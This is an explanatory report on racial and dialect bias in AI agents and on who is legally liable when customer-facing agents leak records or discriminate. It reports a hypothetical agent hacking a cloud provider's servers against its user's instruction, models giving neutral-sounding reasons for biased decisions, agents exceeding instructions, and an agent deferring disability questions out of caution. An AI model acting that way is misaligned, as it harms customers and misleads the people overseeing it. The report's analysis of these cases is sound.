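When a model judges people, how they write seems to matter more than their names. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5. All of them rated people with Black names as more hireable than people with white names, by 3 points on average. But all 19 also rated writers of short introductions as less hireable if they used African American English rather than standard American English, by 31 points on average. The dialect test used only 15 pairs of introductions, so the exact size of that gap is uncertain.

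Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias that auditors can see most easily. Swapping "Emily" for "Lakisha" is a well-known test, but bias against a dialect is harder to check. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes earlier research that found the same contrast. Models portrayed African Americans positively when a prompt named their race but negatively when only their dialect revealed it.

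*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026), the closest test to ordinary customer service, found much smaller gaps. Priest had 1,000 complaints about financial companies rewritten in 36 styles that suggested different ages, levels of education, social classes and places. Three AI systems then decided whether the customer should get money, some other remedy or nothing. Complaints in styles associated with older, college-educated and wealthier people did slightly better, but no gap in the share who got money exceeded half a percentage point.

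Törnberg's models were judging a person, while Priest's were deciding a complaint on its facts. In Priest's test, changing the facts moved the outcomes at least 49 times as much as changing the style did. Priest didn't test African American English, so the two results don't contradict each other. Still, they suggest that the letting company should ask its agent whether an applicant's income covers the rent, rather than whether she sounds like a good tenant.

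Priest also found inconsistency that affects everyone. Two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time. In the one system where Priest separated the causes, the writer's apparent background explained very little of this variation. Rewriting every complaint in one plain style before the decision cut GPT-4o-mini's education and class gaps by about 90%, but it reversed two gaps in another system and didn't make individual decisions clearly more consistent.

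Open-ended advice gives a model more room to guess what a customer wants. In *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment*, a National Fair Housing Alliance study, Samad, Lam and colleagues (2026) asked seven models for zip codes that would suit homebuyers in Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles and New York. The buyers either gave their race or left it out. In every city, at least one model directed Black buyers towards areas with more Black residents, and at least one did the same for white buyers. This is called steering, and the Fair Housing Act forbids it.

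The models often steered buyers by race more strongly when the buyers stated preferences. When Chicago buyers described the same family needs, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 sent Black buyers to the South Side, often to areas with less opportunity, and the others mainly to the North Side. Buyers who gave only a budget and a limit on distance mostly got similar advice whatever their race, except in Houston. Asking the models to work out the buyer's priorities first often reduced steering for Black buyers but had mixed results for white and Hispanic buyers. These models are now old, but the variation between cities is probably a more lasting finding. It means a landlord can't assume that an agent that passed a test in New York is safe in Houston.

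### Giving some customers worse service

An agent can apply the same criteria to everybody and still help some people less. Chen, founder of a company that develops AI for letting flats, imagines two people who ask about the same flat on a Saturday, when the office is closed. One asks about the balcony and gets photos, a price and a link to apply. The other asks about wheelchair access, and the agent replies that a colleague will be in touch on Monday, but by then the first person has taken the flat.

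The agent's caution causes the harm here. Its designers may have blocked questions about disability for fear of a discriminatory answer. Chen would give everyone the same application link and the same chance to book a viewing, whatever they ask. The second applicant could then still apply and book a viewing, but she wouldn't know whether she can get through the door. The letting company could add door widths and step counts to the data its agent can read, so that she also gets her answer on Saturday.

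The language customers use can also keep them from getting help. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) examines quality-of-service harms, which occur when a system works less well for some people than for others. The researchers put 720 questions in six varieties of English to Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant for American customers, and checked whether it found the right information.

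Rufus failed most clearly when questions about a product left out the word "is", as speakers of African American and Singaporean English often do. It got 25 of 36 such questions wrong and usually searched for other products instead. When the questions included "is", as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", it got 6 of 108 wrong. Typing errors made its answers even worse. Software generated the dialect versions, so the test shows how Rufus handled certain sentences, not how it treated real speakers. A newer model may well do better.

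A wrong answer about a jacket wastes a minute of the customer's time. The same failure would matter more if a tenant were reporting a broken boiler, or if she wrote in Polish and the agent understood her but sent her a repair form in English. She might give up, and the company would record one fewer complaint.

### Finding the pattern

The agent told Richardson why the landlord had refused her. But the wheelchair user in Chen's example sees only her own conversation, in which a polite agent promises to help on Monday, so she doesn't know that someone else got a link on Saturday.

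Small gaps are even harder to notice. Suppose an employer's agent gives interviews to 30% of white applicants and 28% of equally qualified Black applicants. Out of 100 Black applicants, the two who lost an interview because of their race can't tell themselves apart from the 70 who would have been rejected anyway. Asking the agent to explain its decisions may not help, because Karvonen and Marks found that models gave neutral-sounding reasons for biased decisions.

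Housing campaigners faced this problem long before AI. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) cites American studies in which landlords mostly discriminated by giving Black renters less information or telling them about fewer flats, rather than openly refusing them, so each renter could easily believe nothing was available.

Paired testing compares how a landlord treats two people, which a renter can't do alone. Two testers with similar incomes and needs, who differ in one trait such as race, ask the same landlord about the same flat and write down what they hear. Samad and colleagues note that enforcement against steering has historically relied on this method. The law firm Spencer Fane writes in *The Next Frontier of Fair Housing Risk* that many investigations examine whether people received different information because of a protected trait, so what an agent says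 before anyone applies can become evidence.

Agents are much easier to test than leasing offices. Chen points out that a fair housing group can send dozens of enquiries from a laptop in an afternoon and keep every reply. The group doesn't need the company's permission or access to the model. Harvey and colleagues, for example, tested Rufus through the ordinary Amazon app.

One pair proves little, however, because an agent may answer two identical questions differently. Testers therefore need many pairs, and they count only those with different outcomes. If the trait makes no difference, each side should get the better outcome in about half of those pairs. Suppose a charity sends the letting company's agent 200 pairs of enquiries, and in 30 of them only one person gets a viewing. If that person is white in 22 pairs and Black in 8, the charity has fairly good evidence that race affects who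 gets a viewing, because chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven less than 2% of the time.

Smaller biases take more tests to detect. At the rates Gao and colleagues found for GPT-3.5-turbo, a tester would need about 1,000 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the model's preference for white names. A test that size would be far too expensive with human testers, but software could send the 2,000 messages cheaply.

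Testers also have to vary the trait that the agent responds to. If a Black tester and a white tester had both asked Harbor Group's agent about vouchers, it would presumably have refused both, and the test would have shown no difference in treatment. Comparing a tester who had a voucher with one who didn't would have revealed the ban immediately, but the charity would still have needed figures on who holds vouchers to connect the ban with race.

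Learned scores are the hardest for outsiders to test. A tester can invent a name for an enquiry, but not a credit history or a record of past tenancies. To find out whether a score disadvantages Black applicants, someone usually has to compare refusal rates by race in the company's records. Outsiders can't normally see those records, and a company that removed race from its data to be fair may be unable to make the comparison itself.

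## Who is legally responsible for what an agent does

A customer who can show that an agent leaked her file or rejected her unfairly still needs someone to sue. She can't sue the agent, because software isn't a legal person and owns nothing. The obvious defendant is the deployer, though in the best-known case about a customer-facing chatbot, the airline that deployed it tried to avoid liability.

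### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked for flights from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare if they applied within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the answer linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied for the refund within a week, and exchanged emails with the airline for months. A representative admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading, but Air Canada wouldn't pay.

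In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued, without giving a reason, that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was, in his words, a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "remarkable". He rejected it because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the company was responsible for everything on the website, whether on a fixed page or in a chat. The argument would have been weak even if a human employee had given the information, since companies are usually responsible for what their staff tell customers.

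Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement that causes loss to someone who reasonably relies on it. Rivers found that the airline owed its customer a duty of care and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a website against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The award seems to be ten dollars too low, because he used C$1,630.36 as the total of two fares that add up to C$1,640.36.

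Lawyers cite the decision far more often than its authority justifies. The tribunal hears small claims of up to $5,000 under British Columbia's *Civil Resolution Tribunal Act*, and its rulings don't bind the courts. Rivers decided the case on written submissions. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented Air Canada. The employee referred to contract terms without producing them and gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. A better-prepared airline might have done better. Counsel's *Chatbots duty of care* says the case is apparently the only authority directly on point, and notes that Rivers cited no authority for finding a duty of care.

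The chatbot also only gave information, a few weeks before the release of ChatGPT, and Moffatt lost money by believing it. If an agent gives a tenant's address to her former partner, she hasn't relied on anything the agent said, so she needs a different claim.

### The company that deploys the agent

Few cases about harm from AI have reached the courts, so lawyers have had to work out in advance how the law would apply. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, does this for harm that nobody caused deliberately. They wrote it for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, which published it in July 2026. It doesn't bind any court, but judges will probably read it.

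The taskforce's main conclusion is that ordinary negligence law can handle AI. Tom Whittaker, a lawyer who sat on its expert group, summarises the position in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* by saying that a careless user of AI is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm. In the earlier examples, the letting company's duty of care to its tenant, Sarah Evans, should be easy to establish. A duty to her guarantor is less certain, because the guarantor never dealt with the company's agent. Whether the company was careless depends on the safeguards within its control. If it did test its agent, a court would have to decide how much testing is enough, and there isn't yet an accepted standard.

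Nobody can predict everything a language model will do, but this gives a deployer a weaker defence against negligence claims than it might seem, as IMDA's working group explained. Harm is generally foreseeable in negligence law if the company could have foreseen that someone would suffer that type of harm, even if it couldn't have foreseen exactly how. The letting company may not have known which question would make its agent read out a tenant's address, but it could easily have foreseen that an agent with 20,000 addresses might disclose one.

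Blycha, Myint and colleagues add in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) that so many published incidents involve agents exceeding their instructions that a deployer ought to know it can happen. They are promoting a registry for AI agents, which gives them a reason to stress the danger, but their point doesn't depend on the registry. The taskforce took a similar view. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that a developer or deployer would be liable for what AI does autonomously unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. If a bad actor misuses the AI, the deployer generally isn't liable unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the company could and should have prevented the misuse. The letting company would therefore probably be liable if an impostor talked the agent into opening Sarah's file, because checking callers' identities is the company's job.

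### Why an agent isn't an employee

Suppose a clerk at the letting company carelessly gives Sarah's address to her former partner. The company is liable even if it trained him well, because under vicarious liability an employer is responsible for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work. The taskforce concluded that this rule can't apply to an AI system, because it requires a wrong by another legal person. If the agent makes the same mistake, Sarah must therefore prove that the company itself was careless in how it chose, tested or supervised the agent.

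A company could therefore replace its clerks with an agent and owe its customers less for the same mistake. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) discusses the obvious remedy, which is to treat the deployer as if it were the agent's employer. Companies then couldn't use the agent's autonomy as an excuse, and would have one less reason to replace staff with software. The UK consumer regulator already holds a business responsible for its agent as it would for an employee, but it does so under consumer law, which places duties directly on the business. That doesn't help Sarah's claim, which is in negligence.

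English law fills a small part of the gap with duties that nobody can delegate, such as an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work or a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that whoever owes such a duty is likely to be liable for harm from AI even if the decision to use it wasn't negligent. Looking after tenants' records isn't an established example of such a duty.

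Employers can avoid vicarious liability by showing that a worker went beyond the job. This defence fits AI agents poorly, though deployers may be tempted to use it. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons wasn't vicariously liable for an employee who had put the payroll details of almost 100,000 colleagues online, because he was pursuing a grudge against the company rather than doing his work. He had a purpose of his own, and his colleagues could at least in theory have sued him. An agent that discloses a file against instructions has no purpose of its own and can't be sued, so nobody is responsible for the disclosure unless the company is.

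It's also hard to tell what an agent's authority covers. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) describes a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website, and asks whether the instruction has unstated limits and when the agent should ask for consent. A human employee would fill in many of those limits from experience and fear of losing the job. Kolt doubts that the incentives, monitoring and enforcement that keep human agents in line will work as well on software that acts very fast and makes decisions nobody can interpret. American agency law also defines an agent as someone who has agreed to act for another person, and software can't legally agree to anything.

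Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, defines AI systems as those whose behaviour their developers and deployers haven't fully determined in advance. On that definition, a deployer that pleads "we never told it to do that" is describing how the product it chose normally works. The letting company bought an agent to avoid writing a rule for every conversation, and it keeps the savings when the agent handles unscripted conversations well.

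Another objection to the defence is practical: the company sets the agent's permissions as well as its instructions. If the company tells the agent never to open another tenant's file but gives it a login that opens all of them, the instruction is a weak limit on the agent's authority. A court would do better to look at the permissions than the instructions. Kolt and Herbosch don't settle the legal question, and a court could still find some act so remote from an agent's job that the company isn't liable. But the defence should rarely succeed when the agent's job was to handle customers' records and it disclosed them.

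### The duties of a controller

The taskforce's statement left out data protection law, which in the UK and the EU is often the more direct route to a remedy for people whose records leaked. The letting company is the controller of its tenants' files, and the ICO considers that organisations remain responsible for data protection when they develop, deploy or integrate agents. A controller must protect personal data with measures that suit the risk and choose processors that can do the same, so it can't simply blame the vendor.

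Sarah would have to show that the company broke these rules and that she suffered damage as a result. But the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in 2023 that the company must prove its security was appropriate, which helps Sarah because the company has the logs. The court also held that a leak alone doesn't prove that the security was inadequate. A company that had tested its agent properly and limited what the agent could read might therefore win even though Sarah's address leaked.

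The vendor's liability is narrower. As a processor, it is liable only if it breaks the duties the law places on processors or ignores the controller's lawful instructions. If both companies are responsible for the same damage, Sarah can claim all of it from either one and leave them to divide the cost between themselves.

### The vendor and its contracts

Outside data protection law, a vendor's liability depends mostly on who is suing. The letting company has a contract with its vendor, so it only has to show that the vendor broke a term of that contract. Sarah has no contract with the vendor and usually can't enforce someone else's. She could sue the vendor in negligence, but she would have to prove that it owed her a duty of care, and the vendor probably holds most of the evidence of any carelessness.

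She would have a reasonable chance, though. The taskforce thought the developer of a narrowly targeted application was likely to be liable for foreseeable harm. A company that sells an agent for lettings knows the agent will handle tenants' files and that some tenants will share a name. A vendor may also be liable because it acts for the deployer. In 2024, a federal court in California let a discrimination claim proceed on the theory that Workday was an agent of the employers who used its hiring software.

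Deployers and vendors usually decide in advance which of them will pay. In an indemnity clause, one company promises to cover the other's losses from certain claims, often up to a cap. Suppose the letting company pays its vendor £40,000 a year, and a faulty search leads to a leak that costs the company £500,000. If the contract caps the indemnity at one year's fees, the company recovers £40,000 and bears the other £460,000. The vendor would have little reason to spend £50,000 on a safer search for this client, even if that would have prevented the whole loss.

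The clause can also protect the vendor instead. Many suppliers ask their customers to indemnify them against claims that arise from the use of the product. If Sarah sued such a vendor and won, the letting company could end up paying for the vendor's mistake. The clause doesn't reduce what Sarah can claim, because the two companies can't sign away the rights of someone who isn't a party to their contract. But it matters to her if the company that has to pay doesn't have the money, or if neither company will settle until they've resolved their dispute over the clause.

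Customers may also face contract terms that disclaim responsibility. IMDA's group worried that every company in the chain would use such terms, leaving all the risk with the customer, who has the least power to negotiate and knows the least about what could go wrong. Some countries limit these terms. The group thought a general warning that agents can behave unexpectedly might not be enough, since it doesn't tell customers what to guard against; a tenant who needs a repair, for example, can't do much with it.

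### The developer and defective design

The developer is often the richest company in the chain, but the hardest to hold liable. The taskforce thought that under English negligence law, the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to be liable for uses it couldn't foresee or that other companies didn't test enough. But the law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does alone. Developers that advertise agents able to run a whole customer service department may find it harder to argue that they only supplied a component.

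Product liability law makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products, even without proof that they were careless. It works best for manufacturing defects, where one item differs from its design, such as a cracked bottle. A claim that the design itself is defective is harder to prove. In much of the US, the victim must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger, which comes close to proving negligence.

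A fault in a language model doesn't fit well as either a design defect or a manufacturing defect. Every copy is the same, so the fault looks like a design defect, but nobody designed the particular behaviour that caused the harm. Herbosch argues that courts should treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which would make these claims much easier. Courts would still have to decide what counts as adequate, and IMDA's group pointed out that no fixed number of examples makes a model properly trained.

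The developer can also argue that its model wasn't the problem, since even the best model can't notice a second person with the same name if the search doesn't return that person's record. A claim against the developer over biased judgments would be stronger, because a rejected applicant could point to the edits Karvonen and Marks made to models' internal signals as evidence that a safer design was available.

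In many places, a customer harmed by an AI agent couldn't rely on strict liability. The UK's strict liability law covers AI only when it's part of a physical product, such as a robot. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, plans to review this. Nguyen and colleagues report that no US jurisdiction has enacted a strict liability rule for AI products.

### The EU's new product liability law

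The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that customers use over the internet. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the claimant can recover full compensation from any of them. They can't use a contract to exclude their liability to her.

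For leaks and discrimination, the British and European approaches differ less than Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) suggests by presenting them as different philosophies of regulation. The EU's Product Liability Directive compensates people for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that they don't use for work. One of its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the rules, states that privacy infringements, discrimination and purely financial losses don't by themselves trigger liability under the directive.

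Suppose a tenant stores photos of her flat in the letting company's app. She may have a claim under the directive if a defect makes the agent delete them, but not if the agent sends them to a stranger, unless the disclosure leads to a kind of harm the directive lists. A tenant has suffered such harm if a leak lets her former partner find her new address and attack her, and might have if she develops a diagnosed anxiety disorder after the leak. An applicant whom the agent rejects because of her race would normally have to rely on discrimination law.

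In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have helped claimants prove fault-based claims, including those over privacy and discrimination. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission abandoned the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The EU has therefore made proof easier for injuries and property damage, which customer-facing agents seldom cause, and left the more common harms to older laws.

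### Proving which company caused it

To win in negligence, a claimant normally has to show that the harm wouldn't have happened without the defendant's carelessness. The members of IMDA's group disagreed about how much harder AI makes this. Some thought it close to impossible for a claimant to pinpoint what went wrong inside a trained model, while others thought courts could cope, as they do with other complicated technology. Herbosch compares the problem to medical negligence, where courts decide cases even though nobody knows for certain whether the patient would have recovered with better treatment.

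Both groups may be right about different parts of the system. Ordinary code runs the searches and can record them, so an expert could see that the agent searched for "Sarah Evans", got the wrong file and opened it. It's much harder to establish why a model revealed a guarantor's debts in one conversation and not in the next. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but IMDA's group warned that this text may not accurately represent how the model reached its decision.

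The claimant also has to get the records while they still exist. Enyo Law advises considering early whether the logs, test results and model documentation are available and how to preserve them. This conflicts with the advice to delete transcripts quickly. If the letting company deletes everything after 30 days and Sarah hears about the leak on day 40, the company will already have deleted her evidence under a policy meant to protect her data. The company could reduce the conflict by deleting the conversations and keeping only a log of which files the agent opened, when, and for whom.

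The ordinary "but for" test can also work badly when several companies are careless, because it can excuse all of them. Suppose the agent opens a file for any caller who passes two out of three identity checks. The developer, the vendor and the letting company each supply one check, and an impostor passes all three because each company did its work badly. Each company can truthfully say that the file would have leaked even if its own check had worked, since the impostor would still have passed the other two.

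Where several parties each breach a duty and contribute to a single harm, but no single contribution was necessary or sufficient to cause it, English courts can instead ask whether a party materially contributed. Mishcon de Reya notes that courts already use this test for industrial disease and clinical negligence, and the taskforce saw no reason in principle why they couldn't use it for AI. Sarah would still have to prove that each company she sued was careless, but none of them could avoid liability by blaming the other two.

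### When every company was careful

IMDA's group tested negligence and strict liability on an invented case that is harder than most customer service disputes. Alice uses a personal assistant agent made by company Y and tells it to ask her before any high-impact action. One night she asks it to book a place in a popular class, for which booking opens at midnight. It needs her details from a document she keeps with cloud provider Z, but Z is down for maintenance. The agent hacks into Z's servers. This costs Z money and exposes other customers' documents, and thieves use some of them for identity fraud. The agent's written reasoning shows that it recognised the action as high-impact but went ahead because Alice was asleep and the class might fill up.

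Under negligence law, the victims might get nothing. Y may not have owed Z's other customers a duty of care, since that would come close to owing one to the whole world. Even if it did, a court might consider hacking too remote from the work of an agent that books restaurants. Some members replied that everyone knows agents do unexpected things, so unexpected acts are foreseeable, but it's hard to limit that argument. The developer, Y, Alice and Z may all have taken reasonable care, which would leave the loss with the people whose documents leaked.

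For strict liability, the group considered letting victims claim from any company in a defined set, such as the developer, provider and deployer, which would then divide the cost according to how much control each had. The law could instead name one company to pay first and recover the money from the others later. Victims would be paid sooner, while the companies disputed the technical evidence at their own expense. Members who opposed this feared that liability would be open-ended, since one agent can harm a very large number of strangers, and that firms might stay out of the market. Possible compromises included capping the amount, covering only high-risk uses, and covering only victims within one or two steps of the agent.

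The choice matters less to Sarah than to Z's customers. She is the letting company's tenant, and a leaked file is the type of harm it should expect, so she has a fair chance of succeeding in negligence unless the company was careful. Her guarantor has more to gain from strict liability because his relationship with the company is weaker. But a compromise that covered only consumers who dealt with the business, or only people one step away from the agent, could protect Sarah and exclude him.

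### How jurors divide the blame

In the US, a jury may have to divide the fault among the parties, and this can determine how much the victim receives. In a study from November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors. Each read two of four short stories in which generative AI contributed to an accidental harm, such as a leaked manuscript or lost business data. They divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system isn't a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it.

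Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension check on both stories, 69 (36%) put some fault on the AI system in at least one of them. They did so more often in the two stories where the deployer had helped to cause the harm. In 71 of the 97 sets of answers that blamed the AI (73%), some of the AI's share of the fault afterwards went to the victim, the user or both instead of the deployer.

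That figure overstates the shift because it is based on the assumption that the deployer should take on everything. A juror who scales up the remaining shares will also give the victim a little more. When the researchers allowed for this, extra blame still moved to the victim or the user in 26 of 95 sets of answers (27%), which is the more informative number.

One participant's answers show how this could affect a claim. In the manuscript story, this juror first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. With the AI excluded, the shares became 25% for the victim, 30% for the deployer and 45% for the user. Suppose the loss is $100,000 and the user has no money.

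| | Deployer takes on the AI's 15% | The juror's actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fault of victim, deployer and user | 10%, 55%, 35% | 25%, 30%, 45% |
| Victim receives if the deployer pays only its own share | $55,000 | $30,000 |
| Victim receives if the deployer must also cover the user's share | $90,000 | $75,000 |

The bottom row shows joint and several liability, under which a victim can collect the full award from any defendant at fault. Nguyen and colleagues propose this rule for companies and people who deploy or use generative AI carelessly. It protects victims when jurors shift blame to a user who can't pay, but not when they shift it to the victim.

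Jurors who know the rule might invent a little fault for a rich company so that the victim gets paid, but an experiment found little sign of this. Two-thirds of the participants learned a rule under which a small change in fault could greatly change the payout. Of their 258 answers, 10 (3.9%) crossed the rule's threshold, compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) in the group that didn't learn such a rule. Some of these changes looked suspicious. One juror cut a victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to save the claim, and gave the same explanation as before. But such changes were too rare to be much of an argument against the proposal.

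The participants read a paragraph alone, without lawyers, witnesses or other jurors, so real verdicts could differ a good deal. None of the stories involved a customer service agent. The results might be worse for victims in that setting, because the customer is often the person using the agent. If jurors decided that Sarah should have worded her request more clearly, they would be shifting blame to the victim, and she couldn't recover that share through joint and several liability.

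Not all legislators have moved in the direction Nguyen and colleagues recommend. When Colorado replaced its AI Act in 2026, it told courts to divide fault between developers and deployers according to how much each was to blame in discrimination cases over certain automated decisions. This is fairer to a small landlord than making the landlord pay for a developer's mistakes, but it gives the rejected applicant a reason to prove the case against both.

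## What leaked records cost the company and what victims can recover

A company that is legally responsible for a leak may still owe its victims nothing. Most people whose records leak never learn whether anyone misused them, so they can't show that they lost money. American, European and British courts disagree about whether exposure alone is an injury, so the same leak can cost a company nothing or millions, depending on the jurisdiction.

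### From the leak to the letter

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a controller must report a breach to its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to the people affected is high, the controller must also tell them without undue delay. A vendor that acts as a processor must alert the company it works for. The UK kept these rules when it left the EU.

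It is hard for a company to become aware of a breach by a customer-facing agent, because when the agent reads out the wrong file, its log shows an ordinary conversation that ended with a satisfied customer. Meta took 44 days to notice that its recovery tool was giving away Instagram accounts, even though the locked-out owners were complaining. Suppose the letting company's agent gives Sarah Evans's new address to her former partner on 1 March, and she complains on 22 March. The 72 hours for reporting the breach start on about 22 March, when he has already had the address for three weeks. A company that never reads its transcripts will find few breaches to report, although a regulator could treat the failure to check as a security failure in itself.

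California's notice law covers only listed types of data. According to Mintz's *California*, a law firm's guide, these include medical, biometric and genetic data and government identification numbers. Home addresses and rent arrears aren't on the list, so a Californian landlord might not have to tell Sarah about the leak that puts her in the most danger. Since January 2026, companies that must give notice have generally had 30 days from discovering a leak to write to the people affected.

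Late notice of a breach doesn't guarantee victims compensation. The law firm Orrick (2026) describes a case in Georgia in which the people affected allegedly learned of a breach more than a year after it happened. A judge dismissed the claim in April 2026 because the plaintiff hadn't plausibly alleged that anyone had misused the data.

### Proving harm in American federal courts

That judge was applying the rule of standing, which requires a person to show a real injury of their own before a court will hear the claim. The leading case began in February 2011, when Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car. The dealer ran a credit check, and the report from TransUnion, one of the three big American credit agencies, carried a warning that his name matched one on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. The salesman refused to sell him the car. TransUnion's software had compared only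 first and last names, the same shortcut that leads an agent to open the wrong Sarah Evans's file.

Ramirez sued TransUnion on behalf of 8,185 people, including himself, under a federal law that lets each victim of a wilful violation recover $100 to $1,000 without proving loss. A jury awarded more than $60 million, and an appeal court cut this to about $40 million. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the award by five votes to four. It held that federal courts can award damages only to people who have suffered a concrete harm, and that Congress can't create such a harm merely by giving people a right to sue.

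On the main claim, over careless checking, TransUnion had sent misleading reports about 1,853 of the 8,185 to other businesses within the period that the lawsuit covered. The court compared their injury to defamation and let their claim stand. The warnings about the other 6,332 had stayed in TransUnion's own files, so those people had no standing. At the appeal court's rate of about $4,921 a person, an award to the 1,853 alone would have come to $9.1 million. (On two smaller claims about badly formatted letters, only Ramirez had standing.)

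The 6,332 class members also argued that TransUnion might have sent out their reports at any time. The court accepted that an imminent and substantial risk can justify an order to prevent the harm, but held that a risk that never materialised doesn't justify damages. It added that the class members had offered no evidence that the risk itself had hurt them, for example by causing distress. Lawyers for data breach victims have been trying to supply that evidence ever since, with mixed results.

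Hackers copied names, birth dates and driver's licence numbers from the American insurer Elephant in 2022, and the company notified about 2.8 million people. Four of them sued. Two had learned that their licence numbers were on the dark web, where criminals trade stolen data. In October 2025 the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeal court for Virginia and its neighbours, let these two seek damages, but not the other two, because as far as anyone knew the hackers hadn't passed their numbers on. The opinion is in the appendix to McCarron's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), in which the insurer's lawyer asked the Supreme Court to overturn it.

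The judges reasoned that publishing information that a person has good reason to control resembles the public disclosure of private facts, a long-established legal wrong. They were much stricter about future fraud, because a criminal would have to buy the number, combine it with other details, and use it before the victim got a new licence. They were also bound by an earlier decision that even a 33% chance of identity theft is not a "substantial risk". If hackers took the letting company's files and about 6,600 of its 20,000 tenants could expect to become victims of fraud, none of them could sue in this court over the risk alone. Nor could they rely on their worry or the hours they spent checking bank statements.

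The same tenants might do better elsewhere. The Fourth Circuit's opinion lists appeal courts that found an imminent injury after hackers stole social security numbers, pharmacy records or health insurance numbers. The Seventh Circuit has been harsher about licence numbers, which it regards as neutral facts that people freely share with banks and hotels. The Supreme Court won't resolve the conflict in this case, because the sides settled and it dismissed the petition (Mealey's, *High Court Dismisses Cert Petition Seeking Review Of Data Breach Standing Decision*, 2026).

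McCarron's main objection was that the hackers, not Elephant, had published the numbers. That objection would defeat many claims after a break-in, but it wouldn't help a company whose own agent disclosed the file. Victims of agent leaks face a different problem, because the Fourth Circuit required the information to reach the public, or come close. Sarah's address reached one man, so she would do better to claim for something more tangible, such as the cost of moving house. Her position is odd, because a leak to one dangerous person can do more harm than a listing that thousands of strangers ignore.

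Victims who wait for actual fraud before suing may still lack standing. Inside Class Actions' *First Circuit Scrutinizes Causation Issues to Find No Article III Standing* (2026) describes a patient of a Puerto Rico hospital where a 2019 attack affected 522,493 people. Someone had opened a mobile phone account in her name, and the court agreed in June 2026 that this was a real injury. But she failed to connect the fraud to the hospital because she had discovered the account more than four years after the attack, hadn't said that she was careful with her data elsewhere, and hadn't shown that the stolen records contained what a fraudster would need to open the account.

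Victims who sue soon after a leak may not have been injured yet. If they wait until someone uses their data for fraud, they may no longer be able to prove where the fraudster got it. That proof gets harder as leaks become more common, since every earlier leak is another possible source. In August 2026 a judge in Maryland dismissed a data breach case because, although six of the 17 named victims had alleged specific harms, none had tied those harms closely enough to the breach (Mealey's, *Data Breach Claims Dismissed For Failure To Show Injury, Traceability*, 2026).

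These rulings probably make the prospects of American victims look worse than they are. Baird Holm's *An update as to standing in data breach class actions* (2025) notes that many companies settle early to avoid the expense of handing over documents, and those cases produce no ruling. In addition, *TransUnion* binds only federal courts. State courts follow their own rules on standing, and some will hear claims that a federal court must refuse.

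### Fear and loss of control in the EU

Article 82 of the GDPR gives a right to compensation to anyone who suffers "material or non-material damage" because a company broke the regulation. The EU's Court of Justice has spent several years defining non-material damage, and its rulings are more generous to victims than the Fourth Circuit's.

In 2023, in a case against the Austrian postal service, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a GDPR infringement alone doesn't entitle anyone to compensation, but that national courts can't require the harm to reach a minimum level of seriousness. Later that year, after hackers had published data from Bulgaria's tax agency, the court held that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage.

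In a 2024 case, a German electronics shop handed a customer's paperwork to the wrong person, and staff got it back within about half an hour. The court held that victims can't recover for fear of misuse if that fear is purely hypothetical because no outsider learned what the documents contained. The same reasoning would probably defeat a tenant's claim if the letting company's logs showed that its AI agent had opened her file by mistake while serving another customer but had told that customer nothing from it.

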